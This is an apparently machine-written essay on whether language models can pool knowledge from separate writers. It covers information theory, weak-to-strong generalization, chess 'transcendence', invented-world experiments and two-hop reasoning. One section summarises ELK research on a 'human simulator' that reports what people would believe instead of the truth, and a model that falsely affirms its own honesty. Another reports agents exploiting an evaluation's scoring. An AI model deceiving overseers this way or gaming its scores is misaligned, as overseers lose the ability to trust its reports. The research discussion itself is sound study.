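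Hintikka's solution was to distinguish two kinds of information. Depth information depends only on the possibilities that are consistent, and deduction never adds to it. Surface information also depends on possibilities that contain a contradiction nobody has found yet. A deduction that reveals such a contradiction rules out a possibility that had seemed open, and so adds surface information. In Hintikka's account, this happens when a proof requires more objects than the premises mention, as when a geometer draws an extra line in a figure.

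This leaves out some hard reasoning. Propositional logic deals only with whole sentences joined by words such as "and", "or" and "not". It never brings in a new object, so by Hintikka's measure its deductions add nothing. But 100 sentences can be true or false in about 10³⁰ combinations, and nobody knows a method that checks every such deduction quickly. It seems better to base the reply on how much work a deduction takes. The product of two large prime numbers determines the primes, but finding them from the product alone may take more computing power than anyone has. Someone who did find them would know something that no one who had only read the product knew.

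The scandal arises only for someone who already has all the premises. A's prices leave open every possible price for the new house, so learning that it is 4 rules out many possibilities for A, even on the strict measure. The same is true of B. Only a reader who had both records and immediately saw everything that follows from them would learn nothing from the answer, and the example has no such reader.

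People who dismiss a model's output as recombination rarely make these distinctions. Goedecke replies to them in *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?* that people also get their ideas by recombining old ones. That is fair, but it doesn't help identify the good recombinations. "Plato was born in 1564" and "the well dates from 1911" both join pieces from different sentences, but only the second follows from those sentences.

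### Can computation add information?

Information theory offers a more exact form of the objection. Let *W* be the world, *X* the written record and *Y* anything that a computer produces from the record. The data-processing inequality states that

*I*(*Y*; *W*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *W*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. However clever the processing, its output can't reveal more about the world than the record does.

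That is correct, and it rules out answers that need a new observation. But it doesn't rule out pooled answers, because *X* is everyone's records combined. A model that has both experts' random bits can predict better than either expert whether the bits match, without violating the inequality.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, object to applying such results to real learners at all. Standard information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, for whom the rules of chess already contain the best move in every position. They propose a measure for observers with a time limit. Among all programs that can predict the data *X* within the limit, take the program *P* that minimizes

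|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)].

The first term is the program's length in bits, and the second is the average number of further bits needed to record the data using the program. For the best program, the first term is the data's *epiplexity*, the structure that this observer can learn from the data, and the second is what still looks random to the observer.

For such an observer, computation can create information. A pseudorandom generator, for example, is a fixed calculation that stretches a short random seed into a longer string. If it stretches 100 bits into 10,000, the string still contains only 100 bits of information by the standard measure. Finzi and colleagues prove, under the usual assumptions of cryptography, that nearly all of the string's bits are unpredictable to an observer with a realistic time limit. But this new information is useless noise, with epiplexity close to zero.

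Other calculations create structure that a network can learn. Finzi and colleagues took rows of 64 cells, each on or off, applied a simple rule to each row 48 times, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The models learned the patterns from one rule almost at once and made no progress on those from another. For a third rule, their predictions kept improving as training continued, and the measured epiplexity was high. All three rules are about equally short, so the length of a rule doesn't determine how much there is to learn from its results.

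One of their experiments bears more directly on imitation. They drew random tables of the probabilities with which each of eight symbols follows another, and used each table to generate a sequence of 512 symbols. The model was given the sequence and only part of its table. The program that generated the data looked up each probability in the full table, but the model had to estimate the hidden ones from the sequence so far. Its final error matched the theoretical best for a predictor that does this and also uses the visible part of the table. Training on prediction alone had produced a general procedure that the generating program did not contain.

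Finzi and colleagues compare this to a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, about murder mysteries. A novelist may choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards, but a reader who wants to predict the murderer's name before the detective reveals it has to reason from the clues. Similarly, a model that predicts what people write may need to make inferences that the writers never had to make.

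This existence proof is limited because no people wrote the data, and because epiplexity measures how much structure a model has learned, whether or not that structure helps with a particular question. Some inferences also still require too much computation. When Finzi and colleagues hid part of the starting row in a similar experiment with cells, the computation needed to reach the best possible predictions grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as one would expect if the model had to try every possibility.

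### Criteria for an inference

So neither the novelty of an answer nor its origin in old material shows whether it is an inference. Four criteria do better.

The first is that the answer is true. Cunningham claims that models *answer* questions, and a false answer doesn't count towards that claim, even if it was validly inferred from false premises. The pooled sum went wrong in this way when a garage was worth having only on a main road.

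The answer must also depend on each of its premises. If the diary that dates the bridge had never existed, a model should not be able to date the well. If it still gives 1911, it got the year some other way, perhaps because most wells in the district are about that old. But a parish register might also date the bridge, and the model could then infer the well's date without the diary. A fair test therefore needs premises that nothing else in the record can replace.

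When a premise changes, the answer should change in the right way. If the bridge had opened in 1913, the model should date the well to 1913. *Deep Learning with Python* reports that ChatGPT failed this kind of test for a few months after its release. It would answer that 10 kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers, because the familiar trick question has one kilo of each. Irrelevant changes should not affect the answer, but the textbook reports that changing only the names of people and places in a prompt could make models of the time perform noticeably worse.

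Finally, the answer should come from a procedure that works across a family of questions. One correct answer to a yes-or-no question proves very little, since a coin flip would be right half the time. The chance of guessing ten in a row is about one in a thousand. The model must also be responsible for the correct answers, rather than a program that checks its guesses. Goedecke remarks that a random number generator attached to a program that checks for primes will produce primes, but nobody would credit the generator with finding them. *Deep Learning with Python* makes the similar point that a new problem can distinguish a student who has memorized three years of exam papers from one who understands the subject.

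A model that works by analogy could meet all four criteria, and so could one that worked out its answers during training and now only retrieves them. A fixed list of answers fails when a premise changes. To find out which of these a language model resembles, experimenters have to vary the premises. They can do this in a prompt or in training text they control, but not in a model that has already been trained on both diaries.

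## Would a better predictor of people repeat their ignorance?

A network might combine A's and B's records correctly and still not give the right price when asked. People who can't answer a question write a wrong guess or "nobody knows", so a perfect predictor of people should do the same. This is probably the most serious objection to Cunningham's claim, because it gets stronger as models improve. A crude predictor may get the price right only because it hasn't learned what A and B don't know.

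The objection applies even if the model has all the information it needs. *Article Review*, a commentary on a method for detecting what models know, points out that a model will deny a fact it otherwise uses if the denial is the more probable text. In the extreme case, a model would write in Danish that it can't speak the language.

Cunningham's linear model avoids the problem by assuming that people record only what they have observed, which gives the computer what he calls "a window directly to the world". Real text mixes observations with guesses and theories, so a model's answer may depend on whether the prompt elicits an observation, a guess or a theory.

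### Questions and records

Suppose a model's training text includes many scientific observations that follow a pattern no scientist has noticed. Cunningham expects the model to answer like a scientist if you ask whether there is a pattern, and say that none is known. But its prediction of the next observation may still follow the pattern.

He illustrates this with two prompts. "Q: where will Venus be on June the 16th?" is followed by a person's answer, which depends on that person's theory of the planets. "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be" is followed by the rest of a record, which depends on where Venus actually was. If the model has learned the planet's motion better than people have, it should answer the question with the position the human theory predicts and complete the record with the true position.

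Cunningham uses the prompts to discuss better priors, but they work equally well for pooled questions. Either villager would answer "When was the well dug?" with "nobody knows", but a good predictor should complete "The date carved inside the well is" with "1911".

He reports no test of the prompts. One limit is that people also write the records, and they misread instruments, round numbers and leave out readings that look wrong. A better predictor would reproduce these faults more faithfully. Another limit is that some questions have no matching record, since nobody can observe that a theorem is true in the way they can observe a planet or a selling price. Given a prompt that begins "The proof is as follows", the model would predict whatever people write after those words, including bad proofs.

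### The astronomer's journal

Predicting a record can require more knowledge than its author had. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, an answer on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of Tycho Brahe, a sixteenth-century astronomer who carefully recorded the positions of the planets. In the example, a model that has read only texts written up to 1601, and has never heard of Brahe, must predict each entry in his journal. From time to time, Mars appears to move backwards across the sky. Training would strengthen any part of the network that helped predict when this happens, even though Brahe never found the laws behind the planets' motion.

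Prediction is therefore harder than imitation. An imitator could pass off a plausible column of figures as Brahe's journal, but a predictor has to get the position of Mars right on a particular night. Predicting the culprit in a murder mystery is similar, except that the novelist knows who did it, whereas nobody in 1601 knew the laws of planetary motion.

This argument shows that training rewards a network for learning the laws, but a network still might not learn them. Astronomical journals make up a tiny share of any large body of text, so a network might improve its predictions more by learning how people end their letters. The website treats it as a separate question whether current designs and data are good enough, and mentions studies in which models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

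### Orbits without forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran an experiment similar to the one with Brahe's journal. They simulated planets orbiting suns, recorded the positions as 10 million sequences, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 (1 is perfect).

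Newton's law also gives the force between a sun and a planet as proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance. To see whether the network had learned anything like this law, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on true forces from 9,000 simulated systems and had it predict forces in 1,000 others. A program then searched for the formula that best matched the network's predictions. Five samples of the predictions gave five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include distance. The search found the correct law all five times when the predictions came from a simple comparison program with access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

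The comparison is a little unfair to the network. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so its positions alone don't reveal how large the force is. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by adding two true forces from each test system to the training data, which leaves only the distance to vary. They also repeated the experiment with 10 million pairs of bodies of more similar mass, and again got a wrong formula. In an extra test on only five solar systems, three language models of the time (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also mostly predicted forces badly, but their prompts didn't identify the numbers as forces.

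An experiment with the board game Othello suggests why accurate prediction may not be enough. Vafa and colleagues took a network that predicted moves and trained it further to reconstruct the board. The boards it reconstructed often contained errors, but they frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true boards. To predict legal moves, a network needs to represent only the features of the board that affect which moves are legal.

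*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the orbit model's failure to the form of its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started each bin with an unrelated random code, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions it could not work out distances. Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers, added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up, and varied how many past positions the network could see.

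With 100 past positions, the network learned something like Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses. A linear formula could read the shape of the ellipse from the network's internal activity almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), but it recovered the forces less well (about 0.9). With only two past positions, the formula recovered the forces almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipses less well. The reason is that, over a short time step Δ*t*,

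next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δ*t*².

A network given the last two positions has everything on the right-hand side of the equation except the acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass, so it has to compute the acceleration to predict well. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve.

This is only a partial reply to Vafa and colleagues. In the simpler simulation, every sun pulls equally strongly at a given distance, so the network never encounters different masses. Liu and colleagues also measured what they could read out of the network with a formula, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network could apply what it had learned to a new task. A network may contain information that it doesn't use. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method finds only quantities the experimenter already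 knows to look for.

The network with the longer view also made better predictions, so training for better prediction would have favoured ellipses over forces. That would be enough for Brahe's journal. Brahe did not know that Mars moves in an ellipse, and an ellipse can be used to predict where Mars will be, which is all that Cunningham's claim requires for that question. But a model that learns to continue a record may not help answer a different question that the same observations could settle. The simulated data were also ideal because they contained no human theories to imitate. A model trained on everything written up to 1601 would learn the astronomers' mistaken explanations along with their observations.

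### A translator and a simulator

A model could answer a direct question by either of two quite different procedures. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes them using the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. A model predicts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some actions would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the video looked fine. To predict that video correctly, the model must somehow represent the tampering. The designers therefore add a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

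The reporter trains on cases simple enough for people to judge. It could become a *direct translator*, which puts the model's picture of events into human terms. If the model represents what is at each point in space, for example, the translator looks up the diamond's position and reports that it is "inside the vault" or "out of the country". Or the reporter could become a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person would conclude from only the actions and the predicted video. If a thief has taken the diamond but the camera still shows it, the translator reports the theft, while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

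The simulator and the translator give the same answers wherever people are right, so training on those answers can't separate them. Where people are wrong, training favours the simulator. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and get 30 wrong. The simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the translator only 970. Asking the model whether it is being honest doesn't help either. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes an imaginary model that calculates what its questioner is most likely to believe, and so answers yes.

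The new house presents the same choice. A translator with both records would output 4, while a simulator would output −1, 2 or "nobody knows". Every house that A or B has priced correctly fits both procedures equally well.

Christiano and colleagues claim only that nothing in this kind of training rules out the simulator, not that training would produce it. Looking inside the model might reveal whether it is a simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses proposals to detect a simulator by its resemblance to a model of human behaviour, since a simulator has to do much of the same calculation as a person.

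*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes to change what the model predicts, much as Cunningham's record prompt does. During training, the model learns how judgments vary with the quality of the oversight behind them. In use, it is asked for the judgment of an ideal evaluator. No ideal evaluator contributed to the training data, so the model has to extrapolate from good judges to a perfect one, and it might instead learn to simulate a very well-informed person. But the paper cites evidence that models have knowledge they don't express. For example, they can often estimate whether their own answers are correct.

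Current models do not perfectly reproduce the ignorance of the people they imitate. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) tested whether models playing a character would use speech that the character could not understand. When the models themselves could translate the language, the paper's net measure of such use was 51 percentage points across four models. But the prompt contained the information the character lacked, so a model could use it just by failing to act ignorant, which is much easier than working out something that nobody has written.

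### Do students copy their teachers' errors?

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a strong model that learns from a weaker one copies its mistakes. At OpenAI, they trained a small model on correct answers and used it as a teacher to label new examples. A larger pretrained model, the student, then learned from those labels. To find out how well the larger model could do at best, they also trained a copy of it on correct answers. Their measure was the performance gap recovered:

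PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct answers 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copies its teacher perfectly gets 0.

Students almost always beat their teachers, but by very different amounts. On 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2, a much weaker model. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers but could recover more than 40% when the teacher and student were closer in size. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

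The students did copy some errors. In many cases, they agreed with the teacher more often than the teacher was right, which is possible only if they shared some of its mistakes. For example, if a teacher is right 70% of the time and a student agrees with it 80% of the time, they must give the same wrong answer at least 10% of the time. Larger students copied fewer errors, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

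When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the data, as it began to fit the teacher's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory and advises against training the student too much. Burns and colleagues expect that a student with unlimited data would imitate its teacher perfectly and recover none of the performance gap. The ideal-predictor objection is therefore correct about this experiment, since the students did better than their teachers only because they predicted them imperfectly.

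Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a few cases, the student then matched the truth more closely than it matched its training labels. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) uses a related remedy for teachers with systematic biases, retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident.

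These gains are weaker evidence for Cunningham's claim than they may seem. Burns and colleagues warn that their student models' pretraining data already included human-level work. The labels may therefore have drawn out what the models had learned from other people, rather than led them to anything new. Burns and colleagues also warn that human errors may be easier for a future model to imitate than a small model's errors were for these students, because the future model will have learned much about how people behave.

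A later study came much closer to closing the gap. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two researchers spent seven days on four published methods, using small public models as teacher and student, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Agents running on Anthropic's model Claude then worked for five more days and reached 0.97. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, each agent had access to an evaluation server. The agents could therefore choose methods by their scores, which imitation alone would not allow. Anthropic reports that the agents also exploited the scoring in ways the researchers had not anticipated. The Decoder reports that the results later disappeared in production.

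Theoretical work helps to explain which errors a student can avoid. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) builds on this inequality:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε).

The misfit is how much the student's answers differ from the teacher's, and ε is a remainder that depends on the situation. The inequality guarantees an improvement only if the misfit is larger than ε. A student that copies its teacher perfectly has no misfit and makes all the same errors.

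Misfit can arise even when the student has no advantage over its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies a student that fits its weights by the same rule as Cunningham's computer, choosing those with the smallest sum of squares. Given the teacher's answers to *m* questions, the student can adjust its weights in at most *m* independent directions, which may be too few to reproduce the teacher. This helps if the student mostly fails to reproduce the teacher's errors, whereas in Cunningham's model, a computer that fails to reproduce a single author can lose only knowledge.

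Ignorance is harder to remove than noise. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds, again for linear models, that a student can filter out much of a teacher's random error, but the teacher's structural gaps limit the student's performance. The student may even discard things it could have learned, to match a teacher that lacks them. If everyone lacks the same knowledge, imitating more people won't supply it.

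Combining A's and B's records helps because each knows things the other doesn't. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) studies students with several weak teachers and finds that accuracy alone is a poor guide to which teachers to learn from, because the student filters out some errors and inherits others. In the house example, A and B have the same expected error on the new house. A second person who had seen only A's houses would be as accurate as B, but adding that person's record to A's would leave the price of the new house as uncertain as before.

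## Do models trained on simulated experts outdo every expert?

To find out whether a network can combine several people's knowledge, experimenters need to control what its sources know or how skilled they are. Two studies from overlapping groups of Harvard researchers do this. In one, a model learns from chess players whose strength is capped. In the other, it learns from invented experts who write about an invented world.

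Both studies use the definition of transcendence from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*. There are *k* experts, and expert *i* answers questions according to a rule *fᵢ*, which gives a probability for each possible answer. Each answer earns a reward, such as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and *R*(*f*) is the expected reward of *f* over a set of test questions. A model *h* transcends the experts if

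*R*(*h*) > maxᵢ *R*(*fᵢ*).

This is in effect Cunningham's strong standard, except that a tie with the best expert doesn't count.

### Why a perfect imitator can't win this way

Zhang and colleagues first prove a version of the ideal-predictor objection as a theorem. If every expert answers every question equally often, a model that predicts their answers perfectly gives each answer with the average of the experts' probabilities. Its expected reward is therefore the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best expert's.

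The model can outdo the experts through the way it picks an answer from its predictions, which depends on a setting called the temperature, *τ*. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*τ* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At *τ* = 1, the model picks each answer with its predicted probability. As *τ* approaches 0, its chance of picking the most probable answer approaches 1.

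Suppose two chess players each find the right move 40% of the time. Otherwise, one blunders with the queen and the other with a rook. Averaging the two gives the right move a probability of 40% and each blunder 30%. At *τ* = 1, the model plays the right move 40% of the time, like either player. At *τ* = 0.1, it does so 90% of the time, and as *τ* approaches zero, it almost always does.

A low temperature therefore works like a vote. In *Transcendence*, a blog post about the research, Zhang and Malach (2024) compare the model to a novice who always plays the move shouted loudest by an auditorium of weak players. Each of these players may blunder now and then, but most of them will avoid any particular blunder.

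The votes can even come from one person. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can outscore a single expert whose only errors are random slips. In another proof, each expert is perfect in one area and answers at random everywhere else. With 100 such experts and a position with 30 legal moves, only one of which is right, the 99 who don't know the area spread their choices evenly. The remaining expert's vote puts the right move ahead, with about 4.3% of the votes against 3.3% for each wrong move. But a wrong move would win if the other 99 chose it just over one percentage point more often than the right one.

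### Chess players and their imitators

Zhang and colleagues tested this with games from Lichess, a free chess website. They trained three transformers with 50 million parameters each. The first learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500, roughly the average rating. Each game was a line of text with the moves and the result. The training data did not include the board, the rules or anyone's rating. To rate the models, they had each one play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of strength. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

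At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500, though the paper also gives a rating of about 1450 for the first. These two models beat the best players in their data only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The third model never did, at any temperature. According to Zhang and Malach, the idea for the study came from an earlier program, Maia 1, which learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 and plays at about 1500.

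Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. Zhang and colleagues compared the first model's low-temperature moves with the moves it would have made at *τ* = 1 in the same positions. By Stockfish's estimate, the lower temperature raised the chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that the model avoids occasional blunders. But some of those blunders may have come from the model's imperfect learning rather than from the players it imitated, since a low temperature suppresses both kinds. A low temperature also improved language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, but that test had no experts' scores for comparison.

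After about 15 moves, nearly every chess position is new, so the model can't take a vote just by counting the moves people made in that position. It has to estimate from other positions how people would play, which is interpolation in Cunningham's broad sense. But these positions are new only in the weak sense that nobody has chosen a move in them yet. Many of the players in the data would presumably find the move if they were shown the position. Zhang and colleagues state that cancelling errors is not evidence that a model can devise solutions a human expert couldn't.

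Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its data were too uniform. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes scattered mistakes, but the same isn't true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. In positions common enough to compare, the moves did vary less as the rating limit rose. But three datasets can't establish the cause, and all three models finished near 1500, which would also happen if a network of this size couldn't learn any more.

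Later work makes that alternative less likely. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) started with the same three models and a fourth of equal size whose training games had no rating limit. They trained copies of each model on the games of individual grandmasters, and the copies of the fourth model played markedly better than the others.

Frisoni and colleagues did not retest transcendence, but they argue that researchers rate chess models in such different ways that the ratings are not comparable between papers or with those on sites like Lichess. This is a problem for any claim of transcendence, including that of Zhang and colleagues, who compare a model's rating from games against Stockfish with people's ratings on Lichess. They reduced the problem by first rating Stockfish on Lichess, although its opponents there were bots that imitate people. An error in the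 scale could more easily explain the second model's gain of about 200 points than the first model's gain of at least 450.

Models trained to imitate grandmasters play far worse than the grandmasters do. The grandmasters in Frisoni and colleagues' data had an average rating of 2,817, but the best model scored only about 70% against Stockfish's weakest setting, which plays like an intermediate amateur. It lost some games by making illegal moves, but still scored only 78% when a program prevented them. So a model outdoes its experts in chess only if the vote removes more errors than the network adds by learning imperfectly, which is much easier when the experts are weak.

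### Three modes of transcendence

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drop two assumptions behind the vote, one at a time. The first is that all experts face the same distribution of questions, and the second is that every test question could also have come up in training.

| Mode | Do all experts face the same questions? | Could test questions come up in training? | How the model gains |
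|---|---|---|---|
| Skill denoising | Yes | Yes | Scattered errors cancel out |
| Skill selection | No | Yes | People write mostly about what they know |
| Skill generalization | No | No | The model combines what different experts know |

Denoising keeps both assumptions, selection drops the first, and generalization also drops the second, because none of its test questions appear in training. These three modes correspond respectively to Cunningham's noise, specialization and interpolation. Only generalization concerns pooled questions.

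Selection can work even for a perfect imitator at *τ* = 1. If the hydrologist and the entomologist are each right only in their own field, and each writes 90% of the text in that field, the imitator is right 90% of the time on an evenly mixed test, while either expert is right only half the time.

Abreu and colleagues prove that, for two experts *a* and *b*, such a model can transcend only if

E[(*rₐ* − *r_b*)(*gₐ* − *g_b*)] > 0.

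Here *rₐ* is expert *a*'s expected reward on a question, *gₐ* is the probability that an answer to it in the data comes from *a*, and the average is over the test questions. So the better expert on a question must also tend to be the one who writes about it, which is essentially Cunningham's condition that people write about what they know. This condition isn't sufficient, because if *a* is better at everything, any answers from *b* only lower the model's expected reward below *a*'s.

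### An invented world

Abreu and colleagues needed facts that no model could have seen before, so they took the structure of a network of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had a language model replace all the names with invented ones. The resulting network has about 25,000 entities, joined by 54,500 facts of 39 kinds. For example, Glimmerhold's place of death is Galadron Abyss.

Each simulated expert has its own copy of this world, with some facts replaced by plausible false ones, such as one country for another or one person for another. To write a paragraph, an expert picks an entity and states the facts about it in simple sentences, in random order. Abreu and colleagues then trained GPT-2, a small older language model, on these paragraphs and had it complete sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is", counting only the true answer as correct.

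In the denoising experiment, every expert knew the same share of the facts and erred at random on the rest. With 100 experts who each knew 20%, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at the lowest temperature. At *τ* = 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. The model can outdo the experts at low temperature because, for a typical fact, about 20 of the 100 agree on the truth, while the errors of the other 80 scatter over many alternatives.

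In practice, people often make the same mistakes. If 20 people know that Canberra is the capital of Australia and most of the other 80 believe it is Sydney, Sydney wins the vote. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that non-experts often share misconceptions, and present selection as the remedy.

For the selection experiment, they divided the facts into 5,000 clusters of related facts and gave each expert a different level of knowledge in each. If an expert knows a share *s* of a cluster, the chance that the expert writes down any given fact from it is

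*αs* + (1 − *α*).

Abreu and colleagues varied *α* between 0.8, where experts write down a fifth of what they believe about clusters they know nothing about, and 1, where they write nothing about those clusters. The experts knew either 1% or 10% of the world. Accuracy rose with *α*, and with enough experts it came close to 100% at both levels of knowledge.

Frisoni and colleagues found a similar benefit from selection in chess by building it into their model. Their best model combines five networks, each trained on one grandmaster's games, with a component that chooses which of them to use for each prediction. Against Stockfish's weakest setting, it scored 15 points more than the model they started from, while the best single-grandmaster network scored 11.5 more. Versions whose five networks were trained on random mixtures of the same grandmasters' games did worse.

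The invented world is a weaker test of Abreu and colleagues' remedy. As the paper describes it, false facts in the selection experiment still come from random replacement, so the experts don't clearly share any misconceptions. The experiment shows that a model does better when people write about what they know, but it doesn't show how much of such writing is needed to outweigh an error that most people make.

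### Questions that join two experts' facts

In the generalization experiment, each expert knows one of the 5,000 clusters, about 11 facts on average, and writes nothing false. The test questions are two-hop, so each requires combining two facts. For example, to name the award received by the screenwriter of the invented work Glyndor Aetheralis, a model must know that the screenwriter is Ithryndor Glaciaris and which award Glaciaris received.

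A question is *within expertise* if both facts belong to one expert's cluster, so that expert can answer it. It is *across expertise* if the facts belong to different clusters, in which case no expert can answer it. Across-expertise questions are pooled questions in the same sense as the villagers' well, so this experiment is the closest of these to the example Cunningham was looking for.

Abreu and colleagues used a larger model here, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. They trained it on 6 million paragraphs of single facts and up to 80,000 within-expertise two-hop statements, which showed it how to answer such questions. They tested it on about 6,000 within-expertise questions held out of training and, as the main test, about 65,000 across-expertise questions. The model had to answer at once, without first naming the person or thing that links the two facts.

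A model could get some answers right without chaining facts together. Some pairs of entities are also linked directly by another fact, so a model might guess correctly just because the two names appeared together in its training data. This could account for about 9% of the across-expertise answers. A better shortcut is to ignore the first fact and give the most common answer of the right type for the second, such as the award that the most people have received. Abreu and colleagues use 20% as the baseline to beat.

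| Training | Accuracy on across-expertise questions |
|---|---|
| Shortcut baseline | 20% |
| Single facts and all 80,000 two-hop examples | 34% |
| The same, with more varied wording of the single facts | 37% |
| Training and answers that spell out the intermediate step | over 60% |

The models knew the single facts almost perfectly, so their weakness was in joining them. But the shortcut can't explain all of the 34%. Even if the model got every question right that the shortcut gets right, it also correctly answered another 14% of all the questions, or about one in six of those the shortcut misses.

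Accuracy increased steadily with the number of two-hop examples. Abreu and colleagues point out that this is an obstacle to improving it further, because each expert knows a limited number of connected pairs of facts, and the 80,000 examples had already used them all. Rewording the two-hop examples made no difference. Rewording the single facts, in styles from plain templates to ornate encyclopedia entries, added only 3 percentage points.

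The paper shows the scores on the held-out within-expertise questions only in a plot. These scores matter because if a model did as badly on new pairs of facts from one expert as on pairs from two, it would be struggling to chain facts in general, not specifically to combine knowledge from different people.

Abreu and colleagues have a theoretical argument for why a model should learn to chain. It could memorize every two-hop answer separately, which takes one entry for each example. Or it could store the single facts and a rule for joining them. If training favours the more compact solution, the model should start chaining once

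two-hop examples ≥ single facts + cost of the rule.

Storing the 54,500 facts and a rule for chaining them takes less space than storing all 80,000 examples, unless the rule takes up more space than about 25,500 entries. The model had to learn the single facts anyway, so chaining requires even less additional storage. By this argument, the model should have answered nearly everything, but it scored 34%. This suggests that training does not simply find the most compact solution, or that a transformer needs far more storage to chain facts in one step than the theory assumes.

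Writing out the intermediate step helped most. For the example above, the model first wrote "Ithryndor Glaciaris" and then the award. Abreu and colleagues say this turns generalization into selection, because each step is now a question that some expert can answer. That is a fair description of the steps, but no expert can answer the whole question, which is what matters for Cunningham's claim. One expert supplied the screenwriter and another the award, and the model put them together. Still, if each step were as reliable as the model's knowledge of single facts, the model should have scored close to 100%. It may have closed more than half of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, but its answers are not yet as reliable as Cunningham's claim requires.

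Some of the 34% might also come from a shortcut that neither baseline covers. When the language model invented a name for each entity, it saw the new names of that entity's neighbours. Entities close together in the network may therefore have similar names, and a model trained on them could use the similarity to guess. A stronger test would change one fact in one expert's paragraphs, retrain the model and check whether the two-hop answer changes to match. The test bed makes this possible, but Abreu and colleagues report no such test.

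The experts in this world also never guess at questions outside their cluster or write that nobody knows the answer. So the experiment doesn't show what the model would do if it had also trained on the experts' wrong answers to the same two-hop questions.

Abreu and colleagues call for tests in more realistic settings and say that their framework doesn't capture "skill discovery". Their two-hop experiment didn't require the model to find a procedure that none of the experts used, as working out the ellipse from Brahe's journal would. Every expert could already chain facts within a cluster, and the model learned how from 80,000 examples. It then applied that procedure to combinations of facts that no single expert knew.

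## Can a language model join facts it learned from separate documents?

Abreu and colleagues' network, trained on their invented world, joined two experts' facts much more often when it wrote out the intermediate step than when it had to answer immediately. Experiments on other networks help explain why, and show when a network can join facts without writing out that step.

### Two lookups in one pass

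A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer updates the network's internal description of the text so far, and the top layer predicts the next word. A model that has to answer immediately must do all its computation in one pass through the layers.

In an example from *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024), one document states that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in the city of Showing. Someone then asks where Russ's spouse was born. To answer, the network has to retrieve Hay from "Russ's spouse", keep Hay as the intermediate entity, and use Hay to retrieve Showing.

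Even a network that has learned both facts perfectly could fail to combine them because they are stored in the wrong order. Earlier research suggests that a transformer stores each fact mainly in a few neighbouring layers. If Hay's birthplace is stored in layer 10 but the network only identifies Hay in layer 20, layer 10 has already run and can't supply the city. Balesni and colleagues point out that facts scattered evenly through the layers would be in the right order half the time. If order were the only problem, accuracy should therefore be around 50%.

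The other possible problem is that the network represents Hay differently when it produces the name than when it reads it. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches it to produce the word "Hay", while training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to predict the words that follow "Hay". Neither sentence requires the two internal states to be similar.

Chain of thought avoids both problems. Once the model has written "Russ is married to Hay", it reads Hay's name as input at the first layer, so it can use every layer to work out where Hay was born.

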